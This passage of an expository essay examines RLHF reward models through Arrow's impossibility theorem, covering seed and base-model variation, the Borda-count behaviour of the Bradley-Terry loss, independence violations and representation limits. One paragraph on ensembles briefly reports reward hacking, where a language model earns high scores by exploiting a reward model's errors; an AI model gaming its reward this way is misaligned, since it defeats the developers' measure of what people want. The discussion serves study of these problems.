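In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) independently trained ten reward models from a small version of Google's Gemma, using the same dataset and settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this variation to the limited amount of preference data and the randomness of training. But it doesn't show that the models rank answers differently, because two models can rank the answers to a prompt identically even if one model's scores are all higher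 by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues' figures avoid this problem because they are based on choices between responses to the same prompt.

The language model trained with the reward can vary too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports training runs with three seeds on the same examples. It suggests that reinforcement learning adds its own randomness, since a different seed can lead the language model to generate different answers and so receive different rewards.

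### Disagreement on unfamiliar text

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that their reward models agree on text like the training data and diverge on other text. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of that agreement, because two models that each get 71% of comparisons right could disagree on as many as 58% of them if they never made the same mistake.

Their evidence for the second half is more direct. They used one of the reward models to train a language model to summarize. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. Some of the fall could have occurred because the five summaries may have become more alike during training,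 which would make them harder to rank consistently.

They also describe an earlier experiment in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset. Bai's group trained a language model with one and used the other to evaluate it. Both rewards rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this experiment may understate the problem, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

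### Changing the base model

Developers normally choose among base models that differ in much more than a random seed. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. The scores produce a complete ranking of a finite set of responses, which is the kind of output Arrow's definition requires.

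All the rankings were positively correlated, but they differed substantially. The clearest contrast was between two models from the same developer. The one based on Gemma ranked versions of "love" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

The ten models also differed in size, developer and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on identical preference comparisons, with the same settings and fixed seeds. They summarized the rankings with a psychological word list that separates "agency" (individual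 achievement, as in "success" or "freedom") from "communion" (relationships, as in "love" or "family").

The Llama model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma model did. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed only over roughly the first third, and never closed. A second dataset with no overlap gave similar results, so on this measure the base model mattered more than the choice between the two datasets.

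The difference between the Llama and Gemma reward models largely went away after training on about 100,000 comparisons or more. But reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the Llama models at the largest amount of data tested. Another group's pair of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group used regularization that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may be why the gap lasted, though nobody has tested this separately.

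In the same experiments, the ranking depended on when training stopped. After 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, the Llama model's ranking of the vocabulary had a Kendall's τ of about 0.75 with its final ranking. If the developers had stopped there, about one pair of tokens in eight would have been in the opposite order. For Gemma and Qwen, τ was about 0.85, so roughly one pair in thirteen would have been reversed. Many of these tokens are fragments that no language model would give as an answer, so the rate for sensible answers could be quite different.

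Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the base models. Before any reward training, Llama already gave agency words higher probability than Gemma did, and Gemma gave communion words higher probability than Llama did. Meta and Google had trained these versions to follow instructions, which might have introduced the difference, but the purely pretrained versions showed it too. One-word answers are an unusual test because annotators mostly compare longer ones. But the 2025 study found the same broad patterns in longer answers, which it obtained by searching for high-scoring sequences.

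### Fixing everything except the preferences

Developers can make the trained model a deterministic function of the dataset by fixing the base model, settings and random seed in advance. They may also need software that adds numbers in a fixed order, because parallel processors can otherwise round differently from run to run. Arrow's definition allows a rule to have arbitrary parts. For example, an electoral law that broke ties using a century-old list would still be a function of the ballots.

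Each choice of seed and base model gives a different function, and Arrow's theorem applies to any of these functions that has the right form. If the seed is left random, the procedure instead assigns each dataset a probability distribution over orderings, which Arrow's original theorem does not cover.

Averaging the scores of several reward models also reduces the influence of any one seed. Thomas Coste and colleagues argued, using computer-generated labels, that such ensembles are effective against reward hacking, in which a language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues later found, using human labels, that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. A finite ensemble still depends on its members' seeds, and averaging over seeds does not remove the effect of choosing Llama or Gemma.

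When the order of the data is fixed, the reward model can depend on which annotator holds which preferences. If two annotators swap preferences, the same labels appear in different places in the dataset, and a single training pass may produce different scores, even though the minimum of the loss is unchanged. Developers can avoid this by sorting the labels by content before shuffling them with the fixed seed.

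Even then, the procedure is a function of the dataset, and one profile can lead to many datasets. The five annotators show this, with three ranking the responses A, B, C and two ranking them B, C, A:

| Sampling plan | Labels | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 judges A and B, annotator 2 judges A and C, annotator 3 judges B and C | A over B, A over C, B over C | A, B, C |
| Annotator 1 judges A and B, annotator 4 judges A and C, annotator 5 judges B and C | A over B, C over A, B over C | Three-way tie |
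| Everyone judges every pair | All fifteen | B, A, C |

The social ordering changes from row to row even though everyone's preferences stay the same. Each fit is the exact minimum of the loss, so the random seed doesn't cause the change. For the ordering to be a function of the profile, developers must either fix the plan before they know anyone's preferences or ask everyone about every pair. Each annotator must also judge a given pair the same way every time.

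A fixed plan gives the procedure Arrow's form, but it can also make the procedure ignore some people's rankings or violate the Pareto condition. Under the plan in the first row, annotators 4 and 5 could reverse their rankings without changing the result. The plan in the second row violates the Pareto condition because all five people prefer B to C, yet the result is a tie. If the profile is supposed to cover the public and the plan names 40 contractors, no one else's rankings affect the result.

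A plan need not be a fixed list of pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes methods that choose the next pair using the reward model's current estimates and its uncertainty about them. One of these methods draws random scores within the range of uncertainty, so the seed affects which questions get asked. Another always picks the pair with the highest plausible probability of a clear win, and is deterministic once the estimates are given. With the second method and a fixed seed, the dataset could still be a function of people's preferences, although earlier answers would determine the later questions. (The system takes its labels from a language model, so in its case the preferences are not human ones.)

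### Is a ranking that comes from the base model imposed?

No dataset covers more than a tiny share of possible responses. Where the labels provide little information about two texts, the base model can determine which gets the higher score. This resembles imposition, which Arrow ruled out in 1950. He called a social welfare function imposed if, for some pair x and y, society ranks x at least as high as y at every profile, even if everyone prefers y. The requirement that no pair be imposed later became known as citizens' sovereignty. The Pareto condition implies this requirement, so a rule with an imposed pair lies outside Arrow's impossibility result.

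The definition covers every profile, so one profile that puts y on top is enough to show that the pair is not imposed. Suppose developers collect comparisons of A with C and of B with C, but never of A with B, and the base model starts with A slightly above B.

| Everyone's ranking | Labels collected | Likely result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A over C, B over C | A above B, from the base model |
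| B, A, C | A over C, B over C | A above B, from the base model |
| A, C, B | A over C, C over B | A above B, from the labels |
| B, C, A | C over A, B over C | B above A, from the labels |

The last row shows that the ranking of A over B is not imposed, since people can reverse it by placing C between the two. Yet in the second row everyone prefers B to A, and the model still ranks A above B. As with the recipes and contracts earlier, the first two rows produce the same labels, so no training procedure could rank A and B correctly in both. The Pareto condition can therefore fail for a pair that no annotator judges, even if the pair's ranking is not imposed. The same argument applies to any two responses that people could rank next to each other.

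In a real network, labels can affect a pair in many more ways, because the same weights score every text. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, training raised the Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". It raised the Llama model's scores for "marriages" and "families". The labels had some influence even on a question that probably few annotators saw. This is evidence against imposition in Arrow's strict sense, though it does not rule out imposition for every pair.

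The alternative reading is that the base model provides a reasonable estimate of preferences nobody recorded. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, which contains evidence about what people value, and any method that scores new text must extrapolate from its labels. A rule that always declared a tie between two responses nobody had compared would also violate Arrow's requirement that rankings not be imposed. Each response would rank at least as high as the other at every profile, so the pair would be imposed in both directions.

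Different base models produce different estimates from the same labels, which is the main difficulty for this reading. If one reward model ranks "freedom" above "love" and another does the reverse, they cannot both be right about what a given group of people prefers. Base models also reflect the values of the people who wrote their pretraining text, which may differ from the annotators' values. Christian and colleagues conclude that choosing a base model is partly a choice of values. A developer makes that choice, usually before annotation begins.

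The 2025 study also found that more common words tended to get higher scores as answers to "what is the best thing ever" and, for most of the models, to "what is the worst thing ever". Christian and colleagues suspect that word frequencies the base model learned in pretraining carry over into the reward. Some of this may be sensible, since a common word is often a more natural answer to either question.

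Even when reward models with different seeds agree on a ranking, it may not come from the annotators' preferences. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data on the assistant's replies, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists, so annotators showed no preference for lists as such. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant with five reward models that had different pretraining seeds. About half of its replies were lists after training with three of the models, and also after training with the ensemble of all five.

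A better test would keep the base model, the pairs and the seed, but replace the labels with those of people who have opposite values. If the ranking of two unlabeled texts stayed the same however extreme the change in preferences, that would be evidence of imposition. If it moved in the direction the new annotators would choose, the procedure would be drawing on their preferences. Christian and colleagues varied the amount and source of the data, but not what the annotators wanted. Their results show that a base model's influence can last, but not that it would survive every possible set of labels.

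One can test whether the guesses are good by asking people about the pairs that the dataset left out. The 2025 study did something close to this with 1.8 million comparisons from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Those visitors were not the annotators, so a mismatch could reflect different people as well as bad guesses. The study reports that the reward models broadly matched the visitors' judgments but systematically undervalued references to groups such as Black people and Jews. It suggests that training for harmlessness may be responsible, because annotators disproportionately reject responses that contain such terms. If so, different labels would have produced a different ranking, so the ranking would not be imposed in Arrow's sense, even though the annotators may have been objecting to what the responses said about these groups.

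## Which of Arrow's conditions would an ideal training procedure meet?

To see how the Bradley-Terry loss alone combines preferences, one can set aside the base models, seeds and sampling plans that complicate every real training run. In the idealized procedure, a prompt has a fixed list of at least three responses, every annotator compares every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. The fitted ranking then depends only on the annotators' rankings, so the procedure is a function from profiles to orderings. Arrow's theorem therefore applies, and the procedure must fail at least one of the four conditions.

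### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

Under these assumptions, the fitted rewards put responses in the same order as the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Write pᵢⱼ for the pooled win rate of response i over response j, and rᵢ for the reward of i. The loss on this pair is

−pᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − (1 − pᵢⱼ) log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ)

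As rᵢ increases, this loss changes at the rate

σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ

which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the minimum of the total loss, these rates add up to zero over all of i's opponents. So

sum of pᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i = sum of σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all j ≠ i

The left side is i's total win rate, which is its Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The right side is the total win rate that the rewards predict. The fit can mispredict individual pairs, but it matches every response's total.

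To compare two responses, add ½ to both sides, as if each response also drew with itself. The right side becomes G(rᵢ), where

G(t) = sum of σ(t − rⱼ) over all j

G is the same increasing function of t for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher total win rate.

The equation is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry, among others, later rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The proof above doesn't need that assumption, which matters because a population of annotators who want different things usually won't fit the model.

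Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result in a simulation, with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was its number. From 0.8 up, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. These risky alternatives had the highest average utility, but each beat a random alternative only about half the time, while the alternative at 0.7 did so 80% of the time. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and diverged from average utility.

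### Domain, Pareto and dictators

The procedure must yield an ordering for every profile. It can fail only when no finite rewards minimize the loss. If a response never wins a comparison, for example, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward falls. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that when annotators compare every pair, finite rewards that minimize the loss exist exactly when a chain of wins leads from each response to every other.

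Occasional labeling errors ensure that such chains exist. If annotators mark the wrong response 10% of the time and a share p of them prefer the first response in a pair, that response has a long-run win rate of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is never 0 or 1. If the error rate is the same for every pair, the order of the Borda totals also stays the same. Another remedy is a small penalty on the squared rewards. It adds a term to G that also increases with t, so the Borda result still holds, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the penalized loss always has exactly one minimum. With either remedy, the procedure has an unrestricted domain.

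The Pareto condition also holds. If everyone strictly prefers A to B, then anyone who ranks B above some third response also ranks A above it, because individual rankings are transitive. A therefore does at least as well as B against every third response and beats B directly, so A has the higher total.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a similar result for a large class of models of noisy choice, most of which have no exact link to the Borda count. Suppose A wins most of its comparisons with B, and against every other response A has more wins and fewer losses than B. If the fitted rewards put B above A, swapping their rewards would make the labels more probable, so the original rewards could not have been the best fit. Both arguments require a reward model that can give each response any score, and Pareto can fail when the reward must be a linear function of a response's features.

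There is no dictator when at least two annotators take part, because the pooled win rates stay the same if two annotators swap rankings.

### A reversal that nobody's view of the pair explains

Since the procedure meets the other three conditions, Arrow's theorem implies that it violates independence. The example with five annotators shows how it does so. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 rank the responses A, B, C, and annotators 4 and 5 rank them B, C, A. With a 10% labeling error, the pooled win rates are 0.58 for A over both B and C, and 0.90 for B over C.

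Only differences between rewards matter, so one can fix A's reward at 0. If b and c are the rewards of B and C, the equations for A and B are

σ(−b) + σ(−c) = 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16

σ(b) + σ(b − c) = 0.42 + 0.90 = 1.32

C's equation adds nothing, because the three totals always sum to 3. Solving numerically gives b ≈ 0.23 and c ≈ −0.93:

| Response | Observed total win rate | Fitted reward | Predicted total win rate |
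|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16 | 0 | 0.44 + 0.72 = 1.16 |
| B | 0.42 + 0.90 = 1.32 | 0.23 | 0.56 + 0.76 = 1.32 |
| C | 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52 | −0.93 | 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52 |

The ranking is B, A, C. Now annotators 4 and 5 change their minds about C and rank the responses B, A, C. Both still prefer B to A, and the other three annotators keep their rankings. The win rate of A over B stays at 0.58, but A's win rate over C rises to 0.90. Refitting gives:

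| Response | Observed total win rate | Fitted reward | Predicted total win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 + 0.90 = 1.48 | 0 | 0.57 + 0.91 = 1.48 |
| B | 0.42 + 0.90 = 1.32 | −0.27 | 0.43 + 0.89 = 1.32 |
| C | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | −2.34 | 0.09 + 0.11 = 0.20 |

The ranking is now A, B, C. A and B have swapped places, although nobody changed their preference between them. B's total is unchanged, and A overtook it by winning more often against C. Without labeling errors, C would have no wins in the second profile, and its reward would fall without limit.

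The Borda count also explains the size of the shift. Each annotator gives whichever of A and B they prefer a one-point lead, plus another point for every response they rank between the two. In the first profile, annotators 1, 2 and 3 each give A a one-point lead, and annotators 4 and 5 each give B a two-point lead because they rank C between B and A. B wins by four points to three. In the second profile, no annotator ranks a response between A and B, so A wins by three points to two.

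*Aggregation* defines a modified independence condition that is weaker than Arrow's and allows this. It applies only if every person ranks the pair the same way in both profiles and places the same number of alternatives between the two. The Borda count meets this condition, along with unrestricted domain, Pareto and nondictatorship. The condition does not apply to the two profiles above, because annotators 4 and 5 no longer place C between the two alternatives in the second profile.

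### When some pairs come up more often

So far, every pair has appeared equally often. Return to the first profile, keep the 10% error, and change only how often the developers ask for comparisons of A with B:

| Comparisons of A and B, relative to each other pair | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0 | 0.23 | −0.93 | B, A, C |
| Twice as often | 0 | 0 | −1.05 | A and B tied, then C |
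| Three times as often | 0 | −0.09 | −1.09 | A, B, C |

More comparisons of A and B give more weight to the majority's 3–2 preference for A, until it outweighs B's better record against C. Each pair's win rate is the same in all three rows, so more labels in the same proportions would not change any of these rankings.

The last row shows the case where a language model generates A and B three times as often as C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines a response's Borda score as its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the same source as the candidates. Responses that the model writes often therefore count for more as opponents, so the ranking of A and B depends on how often the model writes C. *Aggregation* adds that developers may oversample longer or more controversial responses, which changes the rule again.

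Not every pattern of comparisons arises from drawing responses independently in this way, and some patterns can even break the Pareto condition. Take three people with these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |
| 3 | A | B | D | C |

Suppose three people all prefer A to B, but two of the three prefer C to A, two prefer D to C, and two prefer B to D. If nearly all comparisons are of the last three pairs, the fitted rewards can match each win rate almost exactly by putting C about 0.69 above A, D about 0.69 above C, and B about 0.69 above D. This puts B about 2.08 above A, against everyone's preference. The error comes from the labels, not from a base model's generalization to a pair that nobody judged. Sampling all pairs equally often prevents it, because A and B are then compared with the same alternatives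 equally often.

### Two conditions called independence of irrelevant alternatives

The literature uses "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different conditions. The Bradley-Terry model assumes one of them, but fitting the model violates the other.

The condition that the model assumes comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. It requires the ratio between people's chances of choosing y and choosing z to be the same in every set that contains both. The logit model, the natural extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets, makes the chance of choosing each response proportional to exp(r), so the ratio is exp(r(y) − r(z)) whatever else the set contains.

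Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's preferences about text do not satisfy Luce's condition. In their example, a language model guesses someone's favorite pet by answering "dog", "cat" or "feline". Half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the choice is between "dog" and "cat", each gets 50%, so the logit model gives them equal rewards, and "feline" gets the same reward as "cat". When all three are on offer, the logit model predicts that a third of people will choose "dog". In fact half still would, and the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline", which mean the same animal.

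Arrow's condition concerns how a social ranking changes when people's preferences vary over a fixed set of alternatives. Luce's concerns how choice probabilities change when the set varies and the people stay the same. The pet example therefore gives no evidence about whether a fitted ranking satisfies Arrow's condition.

The failure of Luce's condition matters in practice when annotators choose from more than two responses. Xu and colleagues used annotation queries with one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three answers from GPT-4 that were more informative. The learned reward function gave higher scores to GPT-3.5's answers, even where a large majority preferred GPT-4's. For example, suppose 70% of annotators prefer informative answers and pick one of the three at random, while the other 30% pick the short one. Each informative answer then wins about 23% of the time and the short one wins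 30%, so the logit fit gives the short answer a reward about 0.25 higher. With one answer of each kind, GPT-4's would have won 70% of the time and received the higher reward. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common method, which compares responses in pairs.

### Other losses, other voting rules

The Borda count comes from the logistic loss, so a different loss can implement a different voting rule. *Differential Voting*, by An and colleagues, classifies several losses by voting rule and describes the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as "Borda-like". The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual pairwise preferences.

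The table gives the results for the five annotators, without labeling errors. The hinge loss penalizes any preference that the rewards do not satisfy by a margin of at least 1.

| Method | Annotators 4 and 5 rank B, C, A | Annotators 4 and 5 rank B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (Bradley-Terry) | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Hinge loss | A and B tied, then C | A, B, C |
| Copeland rule | A, B, C | A, B, C |
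| Kemeny rule | A, B, C | A, B, C |

"Borda-like" is thus a loose description of the hinge loss, which ties A and B where the Borda count puts B first.

Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote on each pair's labels before training, which gives the Copeland rule without a new loss function. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent systems reduce the labels to majority votes, though this changes nothing where each pair has only one label.

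An and colleagues propose smooth losses that should have the same effect without a separate vote. Their "soft Copeland" loss stops rewarding a gap between two scores once the gap is large, so a lopsided pair can't outweigh several close ones. It also penalizes the squared gaps to keep the scores finite. They prove that the loss favors the majority's choice on a single pair, but they point out that the logistic loss does too, so this result alone can't distinguish voting rules.

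They also show that, in a limit, a score built from the learned rewards counts wins minus losses. However, it counts wins according to the reward model's own ranking, whereas the Copeland rule counts them according to the annotators' majorities. Across several pairs, the effect of the loss depends on the penalty. If the penalty is weak, the gaps grow until each pair contributes a fixed amount for agreeing with the majority, in proportion to the size of that majority. Minimizing the loss then gives the Kemeny rule. If the penalty is strong, the gaps stay small, the loss is nearly linear in them, and the result is the Borda count. In the first profile, a weak penalty gives the ranking A, B, C, and a strong one gives B, A, C. The loss does let developers change the voting rule, but its name doesn't reliably indicate which rule they get.

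None of these rules satisfies independence, although the Copeland and Kemeny rankings stayed the same in the example. In the earlier Condorcet cycle, three people rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each response wins one majority contest, so the Copeland rule ties all three. If the third person moves C to the bottom, the Copeland rule gives A, B, C. A now ranks above B, although nobody changed their view of that pair. Under the Kemeny rule, the original cycle also leaves three rankings tied for the fewest disagreements with people's preferences. Arrow's definition requires a single social ordering, so developers would have to add a way of choosing among them.

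A procedure without a loss has the same limitation. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* replaces the loss with linear constraints. One constraint requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response's reward must be higher by at least a fixed margin. One version of this procedure satisfies the Pareto condition and several majority conditions. If that version returns one ordering for every profile, it too must violate independence, because a rule that follows majorities has no dictator among three or more people.

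### Is breaking independence a defect?

The strongest complaint concerns where the other responses come from. Candidates in an election are usually people who chose to run, but in RLHF a language model writes the responses, and it may write the same answer several times. Suppose seven of ten annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other three rank them B, C, A. A leads B by 14 points to 13 in the Borda count. Now suppose the model adds a paraphrase of C, which all ten rank below B, and everyone considers the paraphrase exactly as good as C. The three dissenters place both versions between B and A, so B now leads by 23 points to 21, even though seven of the ten annotators still prefer A to B.

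Adding a response changes the set of alternatives, so this isn't strictly a violation of Arrow's condition, but it has the same cause. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the problem as especially natural for language models, whose outputs cluster around a few answers with small differences in wording. Developers can remove exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to detect.

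Breaking independence also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose annotators 4 and 5 truly rank the responses B, A, C. If they label honestly, A comes first, as in the second profile above. If they claim to prefer C to A, the labels are those of the first profile, and their favorite, B, comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning inherits this weakness from the Borda count. The lie works because an extra label for C over A lowers A's reward relative to every other response, including B. This follows from a property that Noothigattu and colleagues call monotonicity and consider desirable.

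A defender can reply that an annotator's view of C is relevant to ranking A and B. In the first profile, annotators 4 and 5 rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count favors a response that most people find acceptable over one that a narrow majority loves and the rest dislike. Noothigattu and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which A beats B by 3 labels to 2 and C by 3 to 2, while B beats C by 10 to 1. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are 0 for A, about 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C, which puts B above A. Noothigattu and colleagues do not consider this pathological, because the fit preserves a strong preference and overrides a weak one.

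Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that results of this kind depend on comparing some pairs more often than others. This example does not, because B still comes first when the pairs are weighted equally, with a total win rate of 1.31 to A's 1.20. When Noothigattu and colleagues sampled win rates at random for three alternatives, always with a consistent majority ranking, the Bradley-Terry fit departed from that ranking 16.6% of the time. Real preferences are not uniformly random, so the rate in practice could be quite different.

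The weak point of this defense is that the number of responses between A and B is a poor measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with these utilities:

| Alternative | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
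| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A majority prefers A to B, and A has more than twice B's average utility, but the Borda count puts B first. The win rates are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, almost the same as in the five-annotator case, so we cannot tell from the labels whether B is a sensible compromise or a mistake. The averages assume that people's utilities are comparable, an assumption Arrow would have rejected. Critics of the Borda count similarly worry that it favors bland responses over distinctive ones that provoke both strong support and strong opposition.

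The defense is stronger when annotators make mistakes than when they disagree about values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank alternatives by average utility when individual variation has the same well-behaved distribution for every alternative. That assumption is reasonable for careless labeling of similar answers, but much less plausible for a question that divides people, since some answers will be far more divisive than others.

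The Bradley-Terry loss violates independence, but this is a weak reason to replace it, because any replacement that accepts all profiles, respects unanimity and has no dictator will also violate independence. Replacements do differ in which irrelevant responses can affect a result, and how easily. For RLHF, sensitivity to duplicates seems the most serious form of the problem, because developers neither choose the duplicates nor learn anything about people's values from them. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have formalized a narrower requirement that addresses this sensitivity. When a near-copy of a response is added, the two should receive almost the same reward, and the rewards of unrelated responses should barely change.

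## What changes when the reward model cannot tell all texts apart?

The idealized procedure could give each response any score. A real reward model computes the reward from nothing but its internal representation (or embedding) of the prompt and response, a list of numbers φ(x, y):

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y))

Here g is the reward model's head, usually a weighted sum. Arrow assumes the alternatives are distinct, but a reward model can distinguish two texts only if it represents them differently.

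### Which rankings remain possible

Two texts with the same representation get the same reward, so they tie whatever the annotators prefer. Suppose three responses have two yes-or-no features each, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1), and the representation keeps only the first feature. A and C then have the same representation. B can rank above them, below them or level with them, which leaves three of the 13 possible orderings, counting those with ties. If every annotator prefers A to C, the reward model still ties them, which violates the Pareto condition.

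If A and C have the same representation whatever the labels are, their tie is imposed in Arrow's strict sense. But developers usually train the whole network, so different labels might separate the two texts. Exact ties are probably rare in large models because their representations contain thousands of numbers, but similar representations also constrain the ranking. If the head is a weighted sum with weights θ, the rewards of two texts differ by at most the length of θ times the distance between their representations. Texts with similar representations therefore get similar rewards, and a third text ranks above both or below both unless its reward falls in the small gap between theirs.

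The representations themselves can serve as Arrow's alternatives only if no annotator cares about the difference between texts that share one. Suppose responses A and C share a representation, and an annotator ranks A above B and B above C. This annotator has no ranking of the shared representation against B. If the texts that share a representation are paraphrases that everyone considers equally good, annotators have orderings of the representations, and Arrow's theorem applies to any set of three or more of them.

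A reward that is a weighted sum of features limits which rankings are possible, even when every text has its own representation. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* gives the example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. The middle response always gets the middle reward, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible. Two features allow more rankings. As the weight vector rotates through a full circle, each pair of responses swaps order twice, so ten responses, which form 45 pairs, have at most 90 possible strict rankings out of 3,628,800.

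With enough features, the restriction disappears. A reward model with d features can rank up to d + 1 responses in any order, barring coincidences such as three responses lying on a line in feature space. A model with thousands of features could therefore rank nine responses to one prompt in any order. But it must use the same weights for every prompt. Four responses to a prompt have three independent reward differences, so 768 features are guaranteed to allow every combination of rankings for only 256 such prompts.

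### Does a finer representation make the fit worse?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied how the fit changes as the representation becomes finer. They measure a reward model by its excess loss, which is its average loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows every pooled win rate. Let p be the pooled win rate for a pair of responses, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from that pair. Let q be the win rate that the rewards predict. The excess loss is then exactly

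average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two win rates are. Dong and colleagues call the KL(p ‖ p̃) part the embedding loss, because it comes from merging pairs that people judge differently. The KL(p̃ ‖ q) part is the agreement cost, which remains when no single set of scores fits the averaged win rates. The split is exact because q is the same for all the pairs that the representation merges.

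Their example uses the three responses above. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a win rate of 2/3. The table gives the losses for the best possible scores. Pairs are drawn at random with replacement, so a third of them compare a response with itself and add nothing.

| What the representation keeps | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
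| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

With only the first feature, the model cannot tell A from C. A beats B two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so their average win rate against B is one half, which hides the cycle. With both features, the model can tell all three texts apart, and the best fit to the cycle is a three-way tie, as it was for the earlier Condorcet cycle.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

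excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is the chance that three randomly drawn responses, as seen through the representation, form a cycle in which every win rate is at least ½ + δ. Each cycle counts in proportion to p̃(1 − p̃) for its most lopsided pair. The margin δ can be any number between 0 and ½, and ℓ = log[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)]. In the example, with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for one feature and 0.012 for both.

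As the representation becomes finer, e can only fall, while a lower limit on P can only rise. Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too fine or too coarse, and the best size depends on the dataset.

A finer representation cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, although it can move loss from the embedding term to the agreement term, as it does in the table. A reward model that can distinguish A from C can still give them equal scores, so every fit available with the coarse representation remains available with the finer one. A finer representation might still overfit a small dataset, but the theorem doesn't cover that problem because it assumes that the pooled win rates are known.

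The bound also applies only to rewards whose predicted win rates are never more lopsided than p̃. Dong and colleagues call this condition mild, but the best Bradley-Terry fit can violate it. In the earlier case of five annotators with a 10% labeling error, A's pooled win rate over C was 0.58, but the fitted rewards predicted 0.72.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). The synthetic annotators came in several types, whose utilities combined a ranking, a cyclic part that differed between types, and noise. Each synthetic item had a binary code, but the representation included only the first d digits. Items with the same first d digits formed a group, and each extra digit split the groups further. To represent the real items, they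 used pretrained sentence encoders. They fitted one score to each group by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05 and shrinking steps.

Dong and colleagues plot their results as curves and give no tables of values. In every setting, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as d grows. They report that the total is often lowest at an intermediate d, though for MT-Bench they say only that it may be. If each representation refines the one before, exact fitting cannot make the total rise as d grows, so any rise after the minimum must have another cause. For example, gradient descent may have stopped short of the best scores.

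They ran the same test on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. Because they did not refit the scores for each d, the total could rise.

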